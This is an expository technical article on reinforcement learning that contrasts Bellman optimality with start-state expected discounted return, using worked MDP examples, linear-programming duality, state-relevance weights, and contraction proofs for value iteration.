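# Bellman optimality and expected discounted return as objectives in reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

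## Returns, value functions and Bellman equations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. It isn't told the correct action, so it has to discover which actions bring high reward in the long run, some of which bring little at first. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a researcher watches an agent that already behaves well, the expert, and tries to recover the rewards that would explain its behaviour.

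Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning both depend on what "optimal" means, and researchers use two definitions. The first says that an optimal agent earns the highest expected total reward from its starting states, with later rewards counting for less. The second requires the agent to act as well as possible from every state, including states it may never enter. This second definition comes with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

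### The decision process and its returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities

$$p(s' \mid s,a),$$

the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The condition constrains the modeller more than the world, since whatever in the past bears on the future has to go into the state. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, gave the example of a machine that becomes more or less likely to fail as it ages. His state therefore lists, for each possible source of trouble, how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined that source.

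A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the discounted return is their weighted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance of stopping. If rewards keep their full value but the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the expected total reward equals the expected discounted return. The lecture notes *Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) use this interpretation to derive the theory. The choice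 of $\gamma$ also changes which behaviour is best, sometimes drastically.

The process has to begin somewhere. The start-state distribution $\rho(s)$ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and the start-state return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A chess program always begins from the same position, so its $\rho$ puts all the probability on one state, while a delivery robot may begin anywhere in a warehouse. In both cases, $J$ assigns each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared.

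Value functions keep more detail. They record the expected return from a particular state, or from a particular state and first action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a].$$

In $Q^{\pi}$ the first action can be anything, even one that $\pi$ would never choose, and the agent follows $\pi$ afterward. The start-state return is an average of state values, $J(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s) V^{\pi}(s)$. If one policy has a higher value than another in some states and a lower value in others, which policy is better can depend on $\rho$.

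The same return has another decomposition, by visits instead of by starting points. The discounted occupancy of a policy is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

which measures how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Over all states and actions the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. As Cesa-Bianchi shows by exchanging the order of the sums, the return is simply reward times occupancy:

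$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d^{\pi}(s,a).$$

In this formula, the return depends on the policy and the start-state distribution only through $d^{\pi}$. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same return under every reward function. Several methods of inferring rewards rely on this fact.

In small problems a computer can store one value per state in a table. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and no table will hold them. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters than there are states,

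$$V(s) \approx \hat{V}(s;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ might be the weights of a neural network. The saving has a price. A change to one parameter moves the estimates for many states together, so the designer can no longer set each state's value, or each state's action, independently of the rest.

### The values of a fixed policy

A return has a recursive structure: it is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy,

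$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')\Big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

With $n$ states, the Bellman equation for $V^{\pi}$ is a system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. Its solution is $v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$, where $P$ holds the policy's transition probabilities and $r$ its expected rewards. The inverse always exists for $\gamma < 1$ because no eigenvalue of $P$ has magnitude greater than 1. An analogous equation holds for $Q^{\pi}$, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it to evaluate policies under a reward inferred from behaviour.

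A machine with two states, working and broken, is small enough to solve by hand. Let $\gamma = 0.8$.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run hard | 3 | Working (75%) or broken (25%) |
| Working | Run gently | 2.5 | Working |
| Broken | Repair | −3 | Working |
| Broken | Leave idle | 0 | Broken |

Take the policy that runs the machine hard and repairs it whenever it breaks. Writing $W$ for working and $B$ for broken, the Bellman equation gives

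$$V(W) = 3 + 0.8\,[0.75\,V(W) + 0.25\,V(B)], \qquad V(B) = -3 + 0.8\,V(W).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(W) = 2.4 + 0.76\,V(W)$, so $V(W) = 10$ and $V(B) = 5$. A broken machine has positive value even though the next reward is negative, because the repair returns it to working order. $J$ is 7.5 if the machine is equally likely to start in either state and 10 if it always starts in working order.

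The occupancies give the same answer. From a working start, the discounted number of visits is $25/6$ to the working state and $5/6$ to the broken one. These add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$ for $\gamma = 0.8$. Multiplying each by its state's reward and summing gives $3 \times 25/6 - 3 \times 5/6 = 10$.

### What the maximum changes

The Bellman optimality equation replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all available actions:

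$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\Big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

No policy appears in it. The fixed-policy equation evaluates a rule that someone has already chosen, whereas the unknown here is the best value attainable from each state, on the assumption that every later choice will also be the best one. The equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$. Once that solution is in hand, the policy follows almost for free: in each state, take an action that attains the maximum. Such a policy looks only one step ahead and is still optimal over the whole future, because $V^{*}(s')$ already contains the future. The maximum does make the equations nonlinear, so inverting a matrix no longer solves them directly. For state-action values the equation reads

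$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a').$$

In the machine example, the values 10 and 5 fail this test. Running gently for one step and then returning to the old policy yields $2.5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 10.5$, which is more than 10. If the agent always runs the machine gently, the working state is worth $2.5/(1-0.8) = 12.5$, and the broken state, with repair, is worth $-3 + 0.8 \times 12.5 = 7$. With these values, running the working machine hard yields 11.9 and leaving the broken machine idle yields 5.6. No single change of action improves either state, so 12.5 and 7 pass the test and are the optimal values. The equation must hold in the broken state too, even though a machine that starts in working order and runs gently never breaks.

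### Bellman's equation in the 1950s

Bellman began working on multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects autobiographical passages in which he recalls choosing the name "dynamic programming" in 1950, partly to avoid using the word "mathematical" around a hostile Secretary of Defense.

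Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that solving such a problem takes only a rule that gives the next decision from the current state. The alternative is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and pick the largest, which he considered unmanageable after a moderate number of stages and virtually impossible when outcomes are random. His principle of optimality states the property that makes such a rule computable: whatever the initial state and first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. From the beginning, then, the theory required optimality from every state.

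The 1957 paper has nearly the modern form. With $N$ stages to go, the best total return from state $i$ is

$$f_N(i) = \max_q \Big[b_i(q) + \sum_j a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the decision, $b_i(q)$ the immediate return and $a_{ij}(q)$ the probability of moving to state $j$. There is no discount factor. Bellman studied how $f_N$ grows as $N$ increases, and proved that if every transition has positive probability it grows like $N$ times a constant, the best long-run return per stage, whatever the starting state. The discounted equation drops the stage count, because with $\gamma < 1$ an infinite future already has a finite value. Something close to discounting does occur in the 1954 paper, in a problem about a gold-mining machine that may break beyond repair at each use. The probability that the machine survives multiplies everything it might mine later, much as $\gamma$ does.

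### Forward and inverse problems

In the forward problem, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the agent looks for a policy. The designer must also choose what the policy should maximise. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) describes the discounted sum of rewards as the most widely used of several objectives.

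Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the reward function that explains observed actions (*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, 2017). Many reward functions may explain the same actions. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) gives the extreme example of a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. An inverse method therefore needs a principle for choosing among rewards, as well as a definition of optimal behaviour to determine whether a reward explains the actions.

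Value-based methods use the optimality equation to address the forward problem. They estimate $V^{*}$ or $Q^{*}$ and act greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated value. The best-known example is Q-learning. After each observed step, it moves its estimate of $Q^{*}(s,a)$ towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value in the next state. *Markov Decision Processes with the Expected Reward Criterion* notes that an agent that learns values for state-action pairs does not need a model of the transition probabilities.

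Policy-gradient methods work on the policy itself. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the algorithm repeatedly moves them a small distance in the direction that raises the return:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta} J(\pi_{\theta}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Many such algorithms also estimate values, but as an aid to computing the gradient. Bellman had already separated "approximation in function space" from approximation in policy space in 1954, and thought the latter simpler and more natural, on the ground that the policy is what the decision-maker needs. His own procedure started from a guessed policy and improved it through the functional equation, so it is nearer to what textbooks now call policy iteration than to gradient ascent.

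### Two goals or one

With a known reward and an exact solution, a policy whose values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation also maximises the expected return from the start, because a policy with the highest possible value in every state has the highest average value over any start-state distribution. Researchers often treat the two goals as the same, but a policy can maximise the return from the start without satisfying the equation. Suppose the machine always starts in working order and two agents both run it gently. If it broke, one would repair it and the other would leave it idle for ever. Both earn 12.5 from the start, and neither ever reaches the broken state. In that state, the first agent's value is 7 and the second's is 0, and only the first agent's values satisfy the optimality equation.

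Jarboui and Perchet call the Bellman condition the stronger criterion, and add that it is not well defined for the inverse problem. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out that in tasks that continue without end, discounted optimality compares policies state by state and supplies no single objective function. Under function approximation, this partial ordering may not identify a best policy. Averaging over start states would supply an objective, but *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) treats sensitivity to the start-state distribution as a defect in these tasks. Bellman optimality and expected discounted return are therefore not always the same goal, which raises the questions of when they differ and which to adopt when they do.

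## Deciding what "optimal" means: from the start state or from every state

A policy $\pi$ is J-optimal for a start-state distribution $\rho$ if no other policy earns a higher return from the start:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,V^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi').$$

It is Bellman-optimal if it attains the optimal value in every state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

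Authors use "optimal" on its own for either condition. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls J-optimal policies "optimal" and calls a policy "uniformly optimal" if it maximises the return for every start-state distribution at once. Uniform optimality is the same as Bellman optimality, since the start-state distribution $\rho$ may put all its probability on any one state. In *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, Flemming (2024) calls a policy optimal only if it is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Two theorems about optimal policies may therefore refer to different conditions, and the quickest way to tell is to check whether the definition of "optimal" includes $\rho$.

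A Bellman-optimal policy has to match the best policy for each state, and different policies may be best in different states, so it isn't obvious that a Bellman-optimal policy exists. Flemming proves that a finite MDP always has one. Intuitively, the action chosen in one state doesn't restrict the action chosen in another, so a single policy can combine the best choices of all the others. (A policy with fewer parameters than states can't set its action in each state independently.) For $\gamma < 1$, Flemming also proves that a policy is Bellman-optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to its own action values, which means that no single change of action in any state would improve it.

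Discounting can determine whether a policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal values is itself optimal. Flemming describes a corridor of three cells in which entering the third cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. Without discounting, every action in the first two cells has an optimal value of 1, because the agent can always reach the third cell later. A policy that moves back and forth between the first two cells forever therefore takes only actions with the highest optimal value, yet receives no reward. With $\gamma < 1$, delay lowers the value, so only moving towards the third cell is greedy.

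### What each condition implies

A Bellman-optimal policy $\pi$ is also J-optimal for every $\rho$. In every state $s$, $V^{\pi}(s) \ge V^{\pi'}(s)$ for any policy $\pi'$, and averaging both sides over $\rho$ gives $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi')$.

The converse holds only in part. Let $g(s) = V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$ be the amount by which $\pi$ falls short in state $s$. It is never negative. A Bellman-optimal policy earns $\sum_s \rho(s)V^{*}(s)$, so a J-optimal $\pi$ must earn the same, and

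$$\sum_s \rho(s)\, g(s) = 0 .$$

A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so $g(s) = 0$ in every state where the process can start.

The same reasoning extends to the states that $\pi$ reaches. Take any state with $g(s) = 0$. Then

$$V^{*}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V^{\pi}(s')\Big] \le \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{*}(s,a) \le V^{*}(s).$$

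The equality is the Bellman equation for $\pi$. The first inequality replaces $V^{\pi}$ with $V^{*}$, which is at least as large, and the second holds because an average of action values cannot exceed their maximum. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, both inequalities are equalities. Replacing $V^{\pi}$ with $V^{*}$ therefore changed nothing, so for $\gamma > 0$ the shortfall is zero in every state that $\pi$ may enter next. Repeating the argument from those states extends the result to every state that $\pi$ can reach.

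A J-optimal policy has the optimal value in every state it can start in or reach, but it may do anything in other states. In the machine example, two agents earned the same return although only one of them would have repaired a breakdown. If $\rho$ gives every state positive probability, there are no such other states, and the two conditions coincide.

The two criteria can also coincide when the agent always starts in the same state, provided that random transitions take it to every other state. *Linear Programming* (Van Roy, 2025) uses a two-state MDP with $\gamma = 0.9$ in which the agent receives 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The agent can try to stay or to move, and either attempt fails with probability 0.1. The best policy tries to stay in state 1 and to move out of state 2, and solving its Bellman equations gives values of 9.1 and 8.1. If the agent always starts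 in state 1 but tries to stay in both states, its return drops to about 6.8, because failed attempts to stay in state 1 carry it into state 2. A policy that is J-optimal from state 1 in this MDP must therefore also choose the best action in state 2.

Grand-Clément compares Bellman optimality with subgame perfection in game theory, which requires players to play well even in branches of the game that they never reach. Those plans matter in a game because they can affect whether opponents enter a branch. The weaker condition, optimality from the start state, is defensible in an MDP because transition probabilities don't depend on the agent's plans, so a poor plan for an unreached state doesn't reduce the expected return from the start state.

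The cost of poor choices has an exact formula. Let $\ell(s,a) = V^{*}(s) - Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $\pi$ from $V^{*}(s)$ gives

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\ell(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s')\Big],$$

which is a fixed-policy Bellman equation with losses in place of rewards. The shortfall is therefore the expected discounted sum of the losses, and writing $J^{*}$ for the highest start-state return,

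$$J^{*} - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, \ell(s,a).$$

A bad action reduces $J$ in proportion to how often the agent takes it. In a state with zero occupancy, an action can be arbitrarily bad without reducing $J$.

### An example with one unvisited state

Let $\gamma = 0.9$. In state $s_0$, action L gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while action R gives a reward of 0 and leads to state $x$. In $x$, the actions "good" and "bad" give rewards of 0.5 and 0, and both end the process. The optimal value of $x$ is 0.5, so R is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the optimal value of $s_0$ is 1. There are four deterministic policies.

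| Policy | $V(s_0)$ | $V(x)$ | $J$, always starting in $s_0$ | $J$, starting in $x$ 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and good | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| L and bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| R and good | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.455 |
| R and bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always starts in $s_0$ earns the maximum, 1, by choosing L, whatever it would do in $x$. The policy "L and bad" is therefore J-optimal. It isn't Bellman-optimal: its value in $x$ is 0, while the right-hand side of the optimality equation there is 0.5. (If "good" paid 2, the best route from $s_0$ would lead through $x$, and this policy would not be J-optimal either.)

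With $\rho = (0.9, 0.1)$ the two conditions agree. "L and bad" now earns 0.9, while "L and good" earns 0.95. The difference of 0.05 is the occupancy of $x$ (0.1) times the loss there (0.5).

If the probability of starting in $x$ is positive but very small, the two policies differ only slightly in $J$. With a probability of 0.001, "bad" reduces $J$ by 0.0005, and an algorithm that stops within 0.001 of the maximum may well return "bad". In general, a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum can fall short of the optimal value by as much as $\varepsilon/\rho(s)$ in a start state $s$. A positive starting probability for every state makes the conditions equivalent for exact optima but gives much weaker assurance for approximate ones.

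The proof that Bellman optimality implies J-optimality for every $\rho$ compares two policies under the same weights, so it fails if the weights depend on the policy. Jarboui and Perchet propose judging a policy by the values of the states it occupies some number of steps after the start, with a distribution $\eta$ over that number. They state as a corollary that a Bellman-optimal policy remains optimal for every $\eta$. The example above contradicts this when the regularising term they allow for is absent. If $\eta$ puts all its weight on one step after the start, an agent that takes L from $s_0$ has finished and scores 0, whereas an agent that takes R is in $x$ and can score 0.5. The best policy on this measure therefore takes R, which is not Bellman-optimal. The corollary would be true if every policy led to the same distribution of later states.

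### The linear programme

Both conditions come out of a single optimisation problem. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces its occupancy version to a 1960 paper by Alan Manne. A linear programme minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. For an MDP, the variables are the state values:

$$\min_V \sum_s \rho(s)V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \ \text{ for every } s, a.$$

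The constraints are the Bellman inequalities. They replace the maximum in the optimality equation, because a number at least as large as every action's value is at least as large as the maximum.

Every $V$ that satisfies the constraints lies on or above $V^{*}$ in every state. Let $m$ be the smallest value of $V(s) - V^{*}(s)$ over all states, and let $s$ be a state where it occurs. Subtracting the optimality equation from the constraint for an optimal action in $s$ shows that $m$ is at least $\gamma$ times an average of $V - V^{*}$ over the next states, and hence at least $\gamma m$. Since $\gamma < 1$, it follows that $m \ge 0$. $V^{*}$ itself satisfies the constraints, so it is the smallest solution in all states at once, and any strictly positive weights give it as the unique answer. Van Roy proves this instead by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the optimality equation to $V$.

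In the example, the constraints reduce to

$$V(s_0) \ge 1, \qquad V(s_0) \ge 0.9\,V(x), \qquad V(x) \ge 0.5, \qquad V(x) \ge 0 .$$

With weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, or any other positive pair, the solution is $V(s_0) = 1$ and $V(x) = 0.5$. With weights $(1, 0)$, $V(x)$ drops out of the objective and can take any value from 0.5 to $10/9$. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) accordingly guarantees the optimal value function only "almost surely" under the start-state distribution, which excludes states of zero probability.

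An undetermined value can lead to a bad choice even in the start state. If $V(x) = 10/9$, action R appears to be worth $0.9 \times 10/9 = 1$, the same as L, so an agent that acts greedily on these values may choose R and earn only 0.45. A designer who wants a policy from this programme should therefore give every state some weight, even if the agent always starts in $s_0$.

Every linear programme has a companion, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original and the same optimal objective value. The dual of the value programme has one variable $d(s,a)$ for each state and action:

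$$\max_{d \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a d(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,d(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

(Van Roy's notes use the labels the other way round and call the value programme the dual.) The constraint balances visits. The discounted number of visits to $s'$ equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every policy's discounted occupancy satisfies this equation. Conversely, any $d$ that satisfies it is the occupancy of the policy

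$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')},$$

a theorem from Martin Puterman's textbook that *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) restates. The dual variables are thus discounted occupancies, and the objective is reward times occupancy, which is $J$. Solving the dual amounts to looking for a J-optimal policy.

With $\rho = (0.9, 0.1)$, the dual solution in the example is $d(s_0,\text{L}) = 0.9$ and $d(x,\text{good}) = 0.1$, and the objective is 0.95. With $\rho = (1, 0)$, the dual solution is $d(s_0,\text{L}) = 1$ and zero everywhere else, so the formula for the policy gives $0/0$ in $x$. *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* (Li, Cire and colleagues, 2026) notes that a state with no dual mass provides no information about which action to take there, and any action can be chosen. J-optimality leaves this choice free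 in unvisited states. If $\rho$ is positive everywhere, every state has positive occupancy and the dual solution supplies an optimal action for each.

The dual form makes it easy to add requirements such as a cap on expected discounted fuel use, which is just one more linear constraint on $d$. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* list this among the method's benefits. With such a constraint, however, part of the converse proof no longer holds. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) shows that a policy that is optimal from the start need not be optimal when the same problem begins in a state the policy reaches. Suppose a delivery van is equally likely to meet a hilly or a flat route, and may use one unit of fuel on average. The best plan may be to use two units on the hills and none on the flat. If the problem instead begins on one of these routes, still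 with one unit allowed, the plan exceeds the limit on the hills and leaves the allowed unit unused on the flat. The plan is optimal from each route only if the limit is reset to the amount the plan uses there.

### State-relevance weights

The weights on the values in the objective can be any positive numbers, not only start-state probabilities, and the choice doesn't affect the solution of the exact programme. De Farias and Van Roy call them state-relevance weights in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. The choice matters in their approximate programme, where the value function is a weighted sum of a few fixed functions of the state, such as queue length or its square. With so few coefficients, improving the fit in one region may worsen it in another, and the state-relevance weights determine which errors count for more.

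Two of their results indicate how to set the weights. The approximate programme selects, among the functions that satisfy its constraints, the one with the smallest weighted error $\sum_s c(s)\,|V(s) - V^{*}(s)|$, where $c(s)$ is the weight on state $s$. They also bound the damage from acting greedily on the function it selects. For rewards, and in terms of discounted occupancy, the bound is

$$J^{*} - J(\pi_V) \le \sum_s d^{\pi_V}(s)\,\big[V(s) - V^{*}(s)\big],$$

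where $\pi_V$ is the greedy policy and $d^{\pi_V}(s)$ its occupancy of state $s$ over all actions. The bound is exact for the agent that was misled into choosing R. Its occupancy of $x$ is 0.9, the error there is $10/9 - 0.5$, and their product is 0.55, which is what it loses by earning 0.45 instead of 1.

An error in a state's value therefore matters to the extent that the resulting policy visits that state, so the weights should resemble the policy's occupancy. But the policy also depends on the weights, so de Farias and Van Roy suggested alternating between solving the programme and adjusting the weights to the policy it produces. Van Roy's notes describe a Tetris player built this way, whose value function combined 22 features, including column heights and the number of holes. The designers sampled every 90th state from simulated games, so that common states had more influence. After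 solving the programme, they could play more games with the new policy and sample again.

Alternating in this way may never converge. Li and colleagues derive a policy from the dual variables, smooth it so that small changes in the weights produce small changes in behaviour, and use its occupancy as the next set of weights. They prove that, with enough smoothing, the weights converge to a single solution. In queueing and scheduling experiments, their method needed less computation than greedy updates and produced policies that were at least as good. The gain was largest when the value function had enough features for the weights to affect the policy.

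### When unvisited states matter

A J-optimal policy isn't guaranteed to do well if the agent ends up in a state the designer didn't expect. Someone may push a robot off its path, or a fault may put a machine into a state it would never have reached by following its policy. A Bellman-optimal policy still does as well as possible from there, as long as the transition probabilities and rewards are otherwise unchanged.

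The shortfall formula gives the size of the risk. Suppose that action L still gives a reward of 1 but leads to $x$ with probability 0.01 instead of always ending the process. The policy "L and bad" then loses $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.0045$, which few designers would notice. If the reward for "bad" is changed from 0 to −100, the loss in $x$ becomes 100.5, and the same slip reduces a return of roughly 1 by about 0.90. If the model leaves out the slip, both versions of "L and bad" are J-optimal, with a return of exactly 1. A state's low probability is therefore a good reason to ignore it only if the possible loss there is also modest.

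Changing the start-state distribution has a similar effect. If a firm installs the same controller at a second site where the process begins in $x$, "L and bad" earns 0 there, while an optimal policy earns 0.5. Reusing a policy as part of a larger system raises the same problem, because another component determines the state it starts in. In both cases a Bellman-optimal policy needs no retraining, since it is optimal for every start-state distribution.

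Bellman optimality does not cover a change in the transition probabilities. Suppose L gives its reward of 1 only when it succeeds, and wear reduces its success rate to 40%. L is then worth 0.4 and R is worth 0.45, so the old policy is wrong in $s_0$, even though it was Bellman-optimal before the change. Grand-Clément's notes are about robust MDPs, in which the designer plans for a set of possible transition probabilities, which is a different requirement from optimality in every state.

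In many tasks the difference is harmless. If a simulator always resets to the same state, and the policy will never run outside the simulator, behaviour in unreachable states has no consequences. In a small MDP with known probabilities, the designer may not have to choose, because most standard algorithms return Bellman-optimal policies, as Grand-Clément observes. The choice matters when there are too many states to optimise behaviour well in all of them, because effort devoted to states the agent never enters leaves less for the states it does enter.

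### A test for a task specification

To find out which condition a task calls for, a designer can imagine two policies that behave identically in every state either can reach from the stated start states. In all other states, only one of them behaves badly. The designer can then ask whoever commissioned the system whether they care which policy they get.

If they would not, the task calls for J-optimality, and $\rho$ is already complete. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) makes this indifference an axiom of rational choice. If two policies generate the same process from a state, an agent in that state should not prefer either. Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a state and a policy because the ranking of two policies can depend on the agent's state.

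If a designer cares how the agent acts in states that the specification makes unreachable, they expect the agent to end up in some of them. Either the transition probabilities omit a way of reaching those states, or $\rho$ omits some possible start states. The designer should then be asked which states they have in mind, so that those states can be added. Naik and colleagues point out that changing the start weights means evaluating the agent on a different MDP, with the same transitions but another start-state distribution, and that someone has to supply the weights. When values and policies are exact, the designer only has to decide which states get positive weight, because the sizes of those weights don't affect which policies are optimal. A designer who cannot say whether a fault will occur once in a hundred runs or once in a million can enter either figure and obtain a policy that is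 optimal after the fault. If no one can list the states in advance, every state should have positive weight, and the requirement is then Bellman optimality.

Whether a chess program should be optimal from the start state or from every state depends on its use, even though the rules of chess stay the same. In tournaments it always starts from the opening position, so it only needs good moves in positions that can arise from its own moves and any replies. Customers who use it as an analysis tool will also expect good moves in positions that it would never have allowed in its own games.

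## Solving for the Bellman fixed point

Bellman optimality is a stricter condition than maximizing return from the start, but a policy that satisfies it is often easier to compute. An MDP with 20 states and four actions has about $10^{12}$ deterministic policies, far too many to evaluate one by one. The optimality equation reduces the problem to 20 equations in 20 unknowns. Value-based methods can solve these equations because they have exactly one solution and repeating a simple procedure always converges to it.

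### Why there is exactly one solution

The Bellman optimality operator $T$ takes a table of values $V$, with one number per state, and returns a new table:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The optimality equation is then $V = TV$, and its solutions are the fixed points of $T$, the tables that $T$ leaves unchanged.

The distance $d$ between two tables $V$ and $U$ is their largest difference in any state, $d = \|V-U\|_\infty = \max_s |V(s)-U(s)|$. The score of action $a$ is the expression in square brackets. The scores of the same action computed from $V$ and from $U$ include the same reward, so they differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of differences between next-state values. Each of those differences is at most $d$ in absolute value, so the two scores differ by at most $\gamma d$.

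The maximum over actions can't change by more than the scores do. The best action according to $V$ scores at most $\gamma d$ less under $U$, so the highest score under $U$ is at most $\gamma d$ lower than the highest score under $V$. The same is true with $V$ and $U$ exchanged. Since this holds in every state,

$$\|TV - TU\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V-U\|_\infty .$$

Such a map is called a $\gamma$-contraction. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov et al., 2026) gives the calculation for a fixed policy, which involves no maximum, and states the result for $T$.

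$T$ cannot have two different fixed points, because applying it would leave the distance $d$ between them unchanged while also reducing it to at most $\gamma d$. When $T$ is applied repeatedly, starting from any table $V_0$, each application changes the table by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The changes therefore add up to a finite total, and the tables approach a limit that $T$ leaves unchanged, so a fixed point exists. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to $T$.

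In the forward problem, the reward, the transition probabilities and $\gamma$ therefore determine the Bellman operator and its fixed point $V^{*}$. Iteration from any initial guess converges to $V^{*}$. Different runs may still produce different policies, since several actions can tie for the maximum, but each of those policies attains $V^{*}$ in every state.

The argument fails at $\gamma = 1$. Adding 5 to every entry of $V$ then adds 5 to every entry of $TV$, so applying $T$ leaves the original and shifted tables exactly as far apart as before. In *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the missing contraction a fundamental challenge for learning to maximise average reward, the long-run reward per step with no discounting. They recover a contraction by assuming that certain states remain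 reachable, letting the system stay in its current state with some fixed probability, and measuring distance with a measure they construct for each MDP.

### Value iteration

The existence proof is also an algorithm. Value iteration starts from any table and applies $T$ until the values hardly change:

$$V_{k+1} = TV_k .$$

A sweep is one pass through all the states. The earlier example with one unvisited state can illustrate sweeps if the reward for "good" is raised from 0.5 to 2. As before, $\gamma = 0.9$, action L in $s_0$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, and R gives no reward and leads to $x$. In each sweep, the score of R is 0.9 times the value of $x$ from the previous sweep.

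| Sweep | Score of L | Score of R | $V(s_0)$ | $V(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |

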